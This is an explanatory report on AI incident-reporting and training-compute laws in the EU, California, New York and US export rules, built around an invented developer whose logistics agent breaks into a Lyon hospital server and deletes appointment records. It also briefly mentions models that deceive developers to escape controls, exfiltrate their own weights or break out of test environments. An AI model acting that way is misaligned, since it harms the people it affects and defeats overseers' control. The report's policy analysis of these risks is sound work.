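# Reporting AI incidents and training compute when developers and chip owners answer to different authorities

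## Who holds the records, and which laws reach them

An AI incident report is a formal notice to a public authority that an AI system has caused harm or, under some laws, nearly caused it. Wei and Heim found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had made reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws. Incident reporting laws mostly bind the developer, the company that trains a model. Separate laws govern the advanced chips on which models run. They mostly bind whoever sells, owns or rents out the chips, and a different agency usually administers them, sometimes in another country.

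Records connect the two bodies of law. An authority that receives a developer's report may want to check whether the report is complete and whether the developer's figure for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, is correct. This figure matters because it determines which models several laws cover. The owner of the chips holds much of the evidence but may have no legal obligations to that authority.

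### From training to use

Calder, an invented developer headquartered in California, wants to train a large language model but owns no chips. It rents 40,000 H100 chips, which the US company Nvidia designs, through a reseller that buys computing capacity in bulk. The chip owner is a Malaysian company that keeps them in a building near Johor Bahru, where a data-centre operator supplies power and cooling. Calder has no contract with the chip owner or the data-centre operator. Before release, Calder lets an outside evaluator test the model for dangerous behaviour. A French logistics company, the deployer, then builds the model into an agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools on its own) and uses it to book deliveries. One night the agent breaks into the server of a hospital in Lyon and deletes appointment records.

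In practice, responsibility for a single data centre can be divided among several companies. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, split its programme for approved data centres in two. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it did so to allow for sites where different companies own the building, guard it, own the chips, manage digital security and use the computing power. BIS has since rescinded the rule, but the description still holds. By contrast, some large developers run their own data centres, so one company has nearly all the records.

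| Party | Can record | Normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Code, training data, training logs, test results; the model's inputs and outputs where it runs the model itself | Damage in other organisations' systems |
| Chip owner | Chip-hours, billing, network traffic, often how busy the chips were | Code, training data, what the model does |
| Data-centre operator | Power draw, equipment on site, who enters the building | The end customer, the purpose of the computation |
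| Reseller | The customer's identity, contract and payments | Hardware readings, code, training data |
| Outside evaluator | Its own tests and the model's responses to them | Training logs, later versions, use after release |
| Deployer | The agent's instructions, actions and permissions | How the developer trained the model |
| Harmed body | The damage, its own server logs | Which model acted, and on whose instructions |

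The best evidence on the chip side is *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the privacy policies of compute providers (companies that rent out computing capacity) and interviews with six of them. Providers already keep billing records and readings of power and network traffic, and some log the utilisation of each chip. They do not normally inspect a customer's code or data unless the customer agrees, the cluster needs repair or the law requires it. Usage records are more trustworthy than identity records, because a customer can give a false name or address but can hardly alter the count of chips and hours on which the provider bases its bill. When a customer rents through a reseller, different companies hold these two kinds of record. The Malaysian chip owner has reliable hours under the reseller's name, while the reseller knows Calder's name but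 has no hardware readings.

Power draw is attractive to inspectors because the meter can be outside the chip owner's control, but its value as evidence is disputed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computation such as climate simulation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham are more hopeful in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). In their simulations, the rhythm of a large training run showed up in a facility's power draw, even against most attempts to hide it. However, they compared training with a site that claims to be serving finished models, so their results don't show that power readings can separate training from climate simulation. A meter also cannot show whose model the chips are training.

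Records of a model's behaviour have a different weakness because they expire. An agent's activity log holds all its inputs and outputs, and if the agent combines several models, an investigator may need a log for each. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that some developers and deployers keep such data only for limited periods, and proposes a default retention period that they would extend if an investigation required it. If the hospital in Lyon took months to notice the intrusion, the log might no longer exist.

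Some harm never appears in a company's logs. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that no single party sees every sign of an incident and that some effects surface only when the people affected complain. They cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were production incidents in a cloud service, so the share is only a rough guide to harm among outsiders. US records of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which Wei and Heim discuss, also draw on more than one source. Most reports come through one central system, but air-traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7%.

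### What brings a company under a law

A jurisdictional basis is the fact that brings a company under a particular law. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two that international law recognises. The territorial principle allows a state to regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle allows it to regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Statutes turn these principles into narrower tests, such as where a company or its parent has its seat, how much revenue the company earns, where it sells or where its chips are located.

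US export law can also apply because of where goods originate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes the US government's phrase "the law follows the goods" to explain why a foreign firm that resells American chips remains liable under US rules. A BIS rule of November 2026 extends this reach by placing duties on data-centre operators outside the United States when certain foreign companies use the operators' chips remotely. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

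Calder therefore falls under three legal systems. It is based in California, so California and US federal law apply to it. The chips it rents are in Malaysia and subject to Malaysian law, though US export law still applies to them. Its users and the damaged hospital are in France, and EU law imposes duties on anyone who places a model on the EU market.

Richardson and colleagues stress that control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states, so a legal claim alone is not enough to obtain a document. The operator's nationality can help, because the United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. In the study's sample of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value. The sample relies on public announcements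 up to 2024, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of projects, so the true shares may be quite different.

Calder's chip owner is Malaysian, so US authorities have less power over it. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but a criminal case requires an indictment and extradition. Avellar and Grunewald add that tracing chips through a foreign company's records may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, since it would require access to those records and possibly inspections abroad.

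### Two estimates of training compute

One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. There are two common ways to estimate how many of them a training run took. The first uses facts that the developer holds:

**Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. The 6 combines about 2 FLOP per parameter per token for the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and about 4 for the backward pass, which works out how to correct each parameter. Suppose Calder's model has 500 billion parameters and trained on 35 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³), or 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model from the Chinese company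 Alibaba.

The factor is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a usual range of 5 to 8, which would put Calder between 0.9 and 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That range includes 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, so a developer close to a threshold could fall above or below it depending on the method it chooses.

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. If a tenth of Calder's parameters were active, the estimate would fall to a tenth. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from their scores, needs a separate calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the answers, another to compare them with a reference model, and then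 the training step. The two forward passes take 2 FLOP per parameter each and the training step takes 6, for a total of about 10 FLOP per parameter for every generated token. Which of these stages a developer must include also depends on the law, and the EU has its own counting rules.

The second estimate uses facts that the chip owner holds:

**Training FLOP ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation**

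Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed it achieves in practice. An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Calder's 40,000 chips, running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 34% utilisation, would perform 40,000 × 7,776,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34, again about 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 34% comes from Heim and colleagues, who wrote that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At this peak speed and utilisation, 60,000 chips would reach nearly 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 38,000 would be enough for 10²⁶.

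Calder's two totals match because the figures were invented to fit each other, but real totals can differ even when both parties report honestly. Chips often repeat calculations instead of storing the results, to save memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A chip owner that has not measured utilisation has to assume a value, and assuming 40% instead of 34% would raise Calder's total to 1.23 × 10²⁶. The chip owner's figure is also an upper limit for any single model, since the customer may have used some of the hours for failed runs or other work.

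### Work done and capacity

FLOP count work done, while FLOP/s measure how fast chips can do it. Laws use both. The 2023 executive order, now revoked, set one threshold at 10²⁶ operations for a model and another at 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster. Some research papers use the petaflop-day, which sounds like a speed but is an amount of work. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) defines it as a rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s sustained for one day. Training Qwen3-8B took about 20,000 petaflop-days.

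US export controls measure capacity in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The BIS rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre that will give certain foreign companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). About 758 H100s reach that figure. At 34% utilisation, those chips would take more than twelve years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so a customer can cross the capacity threshold while staying far below a training threshold set at that level. An authority that knows only the customer's TPP cannot tell how much training took place.

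A developer might train a model in stages at several compute providers and stay under the reporting threshold at each. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, because a very high rate is a warning sign even if the customer leaves before reaching the threshold.

### Incidents, near misses and breaches

A reportable incident is an event that a given law requires someone to report, and laws define these events differently. Wei and Heim distinguish harm events from near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, and from hazards, which are flaws that have not yet led to any event. If the hospital's firewall had stopped Calder's agent, the attempt would have been a near miss. Sidhu and colleagues show that the EU's definition of a serious incident depends mainly on harm that has already happened. One entry on California's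 list requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

Whether near misses should be reportable is disputed. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, prefers voluntary channels for them, arguing that broad duties would bury serious reports and make companies less candid. Its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would bear the burden of a wider duty. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. But the worry about candour has independent support. Wei and Heim found that safety-critical industries rarely use one system both to learn from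 mistakes and to punish them, since people who fear a fine tend not to volunteer a report.

A cybersecurity breach is unauthorised access to a computer system or its data, whether or not AI is involved. The duty to report it usually falls on the breached organisation, which reports to a cybersecurity or data-protection authority. The hospital in Lyon might not know that an AI agent caused the breach it reports. Calder might report the agent's behaviour to a different authority without knowing what the hospital lost.

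Even when a report of such an event is filed on time, it may not reach an authority that can act on it, and that authority may not be able to check it. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that having a channel for receiving reports is not the same as having the capacity to respond to them. A French authority could act against the logistics company on the hospital's report alone. But it would need logs from California to check Calder's account of the agent, and billing records from the reseller and the chip owner in Johor Bahru to check the model's training compute.

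## The European Union: duties on whoever places a model on the market

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, covers Calder because the company offers its model to customers in the EU. The Act applies to "providers" that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The term does not refer to compute providers. Article 2, which Better Regulation reproduces, also lists deployers, importers, distributors and product manufacturers, but not companies that only rent out chips.

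Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains that a foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate, as a point of contact, before it starts selling there. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*, the representative checks that the developer has drawn up its technical documentation and keeps a copy available to the authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market.

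That documentation includes the training compute, the training time and the model's energy consumption, as Springlex's *Annex 11* sets out. A metered energy figure would be a useful check on the compute figure. But a developer that does not know its energy use may calculate it from the compute, and the result cannot then be used to check the compute figure. Calder would probably have to calculate its energy use this way, since the data-centre operator reads the meter.

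The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a model is on the market. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model is on the market if it is offered as a download, through a chatbot or through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). It is also on the market if it is used in an internal process that is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU.

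A developer can stay outside the Act by clearly excluding the EU market. Suppose Calder supplied its model only to customers elsewhere, on terms that barred any use in the EU, but one customer built the model into a product and sold it in France. Under the guidelines, that customer would count as the model's provider. The Commission would then be dealing with a company that has none of the training records.

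### Notification at 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act's heavier duties, including incident reporting, apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Calder's model used about ten times that amount. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

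The deadline can fall before training begins. Because developers allocate chips in advance, they are expected under the guidelines to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities. At a steady pace, Calder's run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on its ninth day, but the two weeks would start when Calder's planned total first exceeded that threshold. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, because any further training of the model counts toward the same total.

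The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of the method. Calder would report 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither item would show the Commission whose chips Calder used or how many hours the reseller billed.

A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can cite benchmark results as evidence but not safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks those safeguards address.

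If a developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk once it learns of it, and can fine the developer. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a model. The chip owner may be the first outsider to see signs of a very large training run, but Article 52 does not oblige it to alert anyone. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the difficulty of verifying declared and undeclared training runs. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. Outsiders can check whether a released model is missing from the list, but they may not know about one still in training.

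### What the developer must count

As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its guidelines give examples on both sides:

| Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
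| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or starts from | Training the parent model in distillation |
| Any other computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Training reward models, failed experiments, and repeating calculations to save memory |

Discarded samples count because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. If Calder produced 100 answers and trained on the best ten, it would count the computation used to generate all 100.

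The rules treat distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, much more leniently. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP training a small model and another 10²⁴ generating private data from its parent. The total is 9 × 10²⁴, under the threshold, even if the parent took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The developer would not have to notify the Commission on compute grounds, though the Commission could still designate the small model based on its capabilities.

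The chip owner's records include repeated calculations, which EU rules exclude from the developer's figure. The developer's figure is therefore lower, but correct under those rules. An authority that had only the chip owner's total to compare it with might suspect underreporting unless it knew how the developer had set up its training software.

The guidelines have no separate rule for reinforcement learning. Generating answers for the model to learn from appears to count toward training compute, since this produces private training data, while training the reward model that scores those answers does not. The guidelines don't make clear whether running the reward model counts, so two careful developers could report different totals for the same training run.

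### Methods and the 30% margin

Developers may choose any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They should document their assumptions. The guidelines describe both formulas from the previous section.

With a 30% margin, a developer could estimate its training compute at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure is 1.04 × 10²⁵. The estimate would not trigger notification even though the true figure is over the threshold. An honest developer could therefore exceed the threshold without knowing it, and the Commission might never receive its estimate.

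An assumption about utilisation can use up the whole margin. The guidelines give the example of a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At Calder's 34%, the estimate would be about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a third less.

The guidelines also count every operation equally, whatever its bit length, unlike the US measure of total processing performance. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A chip owner that assumes its customer used 16-bit arithmetic could therefore underestimate the compute used in an 8-bit run by half, even if it has the right figures for hours and utilisation.

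### When a customer becomes the provider

A company that modifies another developer's model may become the provider of the new version. Under the guidelines, this depends mainly on whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Calder's model, the threshold would be 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than a logistics company is likely to use to adapt an agent. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify.

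However, the logistics company may not know Calder's figure. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the cutoff drops to a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same modification could therefore make one customer a provider but not another, depending on what Calder had told each of them.

A company that crosses the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models. Its documentation only has to cover the modification, so the records of the original training stay with Calder. Below the threshold, Calder appears to remain responsible for reporting incidents involving the model, even if a customer's changes contributed to an incident and only the customer has records of those changes.

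### Serious incidents

*Article 55*, in activeMind.legal's edition, requires developers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents. They must report these "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident for AI systems, and the guidelines apply the same definition to models. An incident or malfunction qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

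- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The AI Office also includes serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, such as cyberattacks and the exfiltration of the model's parameters by an intruder or by the model itself.

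Whether the break-in at Lyon qualifies depends largely on facts that the hospital has. If a patient missed urgent treatment because the agent deleted an appointment, that could count as serious harm to health. If staff restored the records from a backup within an hour, the disruption was hardly irreversible. The cybersecurity category might still apply, but it is unclear whether a breach "related to the model" means only an attack on Calder's systems or also includes an attack by the model on someone else's.

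Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, which requires reports to national market surveillance authorities. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from the one in Article 55. An agent that books deliveries is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the logistics company would probably have nothing to report under Article 73.

### Deadlines under the Code of Practice

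The Act sets no number of days for reports about general-purpose models. The deadlines come from a voluntary code that developers can sign to demonstrate compliance. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set them by type of harm:

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
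| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Article 55 of the Act does not contain the two shortest deadlines, although BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes them to the Act. If they were in the Act, they would bind every developer of a systemic-risk model.

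The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that reasonable suspicion is enough to start the two-day deadline. But if the hospital took four months to trace the intrusion to an AI agent, Calder could file its first report four months after the intrusion and still meet the deadline. To shorten such delays, the Code requires signatories to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and third parties a clear way to report incidents to them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

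A report must cover when the incident happened, the harm, who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective action and the root cause. Signatories also include related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses. They update the AI Office every four weeks until they resolve the incident and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must keep records of the incident for at least five years.

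Calder would need facts from the hospital and the logistics company to complete such a report. The duty to keep records covers only what Calder has collected, so it would not stop the logistics company from deleting its own logs after a month. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, gives the Commission's view that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but leaves open whether this will hold in practice.

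Developers that do not sign the Code have the same duties under the Act as those that do. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Under the guidelines, non-signatories are expected to tell the AI Office what measures they have taken and how these satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code. They may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine to reflect commitments they have carried out. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act.

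### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on developers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For models placed on the market before the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition, allows the Commission to ask a developer for its documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A request is not a finding that the developer has broken the law. Article 91 does not require the Commission to publish its requests, so the public record depends on what the Commission or the developer chooses to disclose.

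Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of enforcement, since the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about how developers trained their models. *Article 92* (also in the European Commission's edition) allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the developer's answers are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

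*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request as much access as the developer's own employees have to the model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the developer cannot track the tests.

Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must normally act within five years of the conduct. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement.

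### Whether these powers reach a compute provider

Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission sends its requests to the provider of the model, and that company or its representative must answer. Neither article gives the Commission power over a company just because it provides compute. A company that trains models on its own chips, as Google does, must answer as a developer, and the Commission can ask for its hardware records too. Calder's chip owner only rents out capacity, so the articles do not apply to it.

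The implementing regulation's closest reference to the chips is its mention of hosting infrastructure. But the duty to provide access falls on the developer, and the computers that host a finished model may not be the ones that trained it. If Calder ran its model from a data centre in Ireland, access to that site would reveal nothing about the 90 days of training in Johor Bahru.

The Commission could ask Calder for the reseller's invoices as additional information. Calder might also persuade the reseller to obtain usage records from the chip owner. But if Calder did not have those records, the Commission could not use the two articles to demand them from the chip owner.

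This limits how well the AI Office can check a compute figure. With access to the weights, it can count the model's parameters. The other number in the formula, the number of training tokens, would still come from Calder's own logs. The AI Office could check whether the logs, invoices and declared total agree, but it could not compare them with hardware records produced independently of Calder.

Complaints are another source of information, though a narrow one. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open to companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. The logistics company could use it to allege that Calder had broken the Act. The reseller and the chip owner have better evidence about training compute, but they do not qualify to use the channel.

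### Energy reports from data centres

Separate EU rules, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a delegated regulation of March 2024, require operators of data centres in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand to report every year to a European database, in some countries through a national authority. They give the site's location, owner and operator, its total energy use and the share that IT equipment consumed, and its water use, reuse of waste heat, renewable energy and data traffic. The Commission runs the database and publishes only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole.

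The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the main obstacle is what the reports contain. Operators do not list their customers or the jobs they ran, and each figure covers a whole site for a year. Suppose Calder had trained its model in Frankfurt, and each of its 40,000 chips drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. Over 90 days the run would have used about 121 gigawatt-hours. If the site used 1,300 gigawatt-hours that year, the run would be 9% of the reported total and could not be distinguished from other customers' use. The actual site is in Malaysia, so its operator does not have to report to the EU database.

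In April 2025, the Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act intended to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. With more capacity in the EU, more training runs would take place at sites that file energy reports, but those reports would still not identify the developer. The AI Office could check a figure like Calder's only if EU law required compute providers to keep usage records for each customer and gave the office a right to see them. Even then, the law would cover a chip owner in Johor Bahru only if it also applied outside the EU.

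## The United States: state incident laws and federal requests to developers

California, where Calder is based, has required developers of the largest models to report serious incidents since January 2026. New York will do so from January 2027. No federal law has a similar requirement, although a White House task force told AI companies in October 2026 that reporting was mandatory.

### California and New York

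California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Extra duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

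*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, except that it has a much shorter reporting deadline and requires more detailed safety frameworks. The table does not cover Illinois's measure, SB 315.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue threshold | More than $500 million, for the stricter tier | More than $500 million |
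| Reportable incident | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls | Similar to California's |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; 24-hour notices go to an appropriate authority, such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
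| Outside checks | No compulsory audit; large developers must describe how they work with third parties | Similar, but the framework must give more detail |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Governor Kathy Hochul announced New York's recipient and penalties when she signed the act in December 2025.

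California would probably not require a report of the break-in at Lyon unless the missing appointments led to an injury. It would probably not require one for the theft of Calder's model weights either, if nobody was hurt. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, must report a theft of weights within five days even if nobody is hurt. California's entry on catastrophic risk is no wider, because the statute limits that term to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

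In the statutory text that Kodama and Chen quote, California's 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the incident, including any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. National Law Review instead describes it as a faster report to the Office of Emergency Services. Under the statutory wording, if Calder discovered that its agent was still deleting the records of patients due for surgery, it would have a day to warn someone who could act, perhaps the French police. The Office of Emergency Services might not hear about it for another two weeks.

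SB 53's penalty clause names only large developers. A developer that earned $300 million last year, too little to count as large, would have to report critical safety incidents, but the clause would not apply if it failed to do so. A large developer can also be liable for breaking its own published safety framework, which makes the promises in that framework enforceable.

### Compute figures that California does not receive

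Training compute determines whether SB 53 applies to Calder. The total includes compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. But the developer does not have to report that total to the state, and SB 53 does not give detailed examples of what to count, as the EU does.

This matters most for a developer near the threshold. Calder's estimate can fall above or below 10²⁶ FLOP depending on its method, and Calder might conclude in good faith from the lower figure that the law did not apply. California would receive neither figure, so the Office of Emergency Services would have no reason to question Calder's choice of method.

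The EU requires notification at a tenth of California's threshold. A developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to send its estimate to the European Commission but would have no duties under SB 53.

Owning chips does not make a company subject to these duties in California or New York. SB 53 applies to whoever trains the model, so Google, which trains models on its own chips, has to comply as a developer. Calder's reseller and its Malaysian chip owner do not train models, so they have nothing to report. The law also does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand their billing or usage records.

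Calder's own incident report could be short. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. It does not require the agent's activity log. California's Attorney General enforces the law through civil actions and could use one to seek more documents from Calder. Getting documents from Johor Bahru would be much harder, for the same reasons that US export officials struggle to obtain records abroad.

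SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, so the hospital or an engineer at the reseller could supply some of the missing information. Calder's own staff would know more about its training compute. Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53 protects California-based employees who work on risk if they report evidence of a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Older state law protects any California-based employee who reports a breach of SB 53 to a government agency. The chip owner's staff in Malaysia have no such protection.

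### Models used only inside the company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, for example to write software or run experiments. During that time, no customers can notice a fault. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule in writing.

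These summaries give California an early indication that a developer considers an unreleased model dangerous, which a list of incidents cannot do. However, the state receives the developer's conclusions, not the test results or logs behind them. If the developer's tests missed a dangerous ability, its summary would miss it too. With annual revenue of $300 million, Calder would not have to send any summaries, even if it used the same kind of model in the same way as a larger competitor.

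### Federal compliance in place of California's

SB 53 lets a developer meet California's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services must first designate the standard by regulation. It may choose a federal law, regulation or guidance document, provided that the reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and that the document is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer then declares that it will follow the designated standard. If it doesn't follow the standard after declaring that it will, it violates SB 53.

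The federal standard does not have to require that reports go to California, so Calder could report only to a federal agency. California could still act against Calder for failing to make a report, but it would need to learn of the failure from the federal agency, a whistleblower or the press.

### What federal law already covered

Before the events of autumn 2026, federal law covered AI incidents mainly through rules written for other purposes. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes several of these rules. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. Some health and finance companies must report leaks of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that conceals known dangers or makes false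 claims about its safeguards.

A developer that discovers alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty to disclose it under any of these rules. If Calder's agent had broken out of a test environment without causing a data breach or a loss to investors, Calder could probably have kept quiet. Between June and November 2026, members of Congress and federal officials proposed several ways to change this:

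| Federal step | Legal force | Who would receive reports | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act and FRONTIER Act | None unless Congress passes them | The Commerce Department, under the AI Incident Reporting Act | None yet |
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary | No government recipient | Auditors and board committees that the companies appoint |
| Task force statement, 9 October | Officials call reporting mandatory, but no federal statute requires it | The federal government, through a channel still under design | No penalty specified |
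| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, 16 October | Voluntary guidance | NIST and the NSA for AI incidents; CISA and law enforcement where other laws require it | None of their own |
| Liability proposal, 12 November | Recommendation to agencies | No new recipient | Would limit enforcement for 12 months |

### Two bills in Congress

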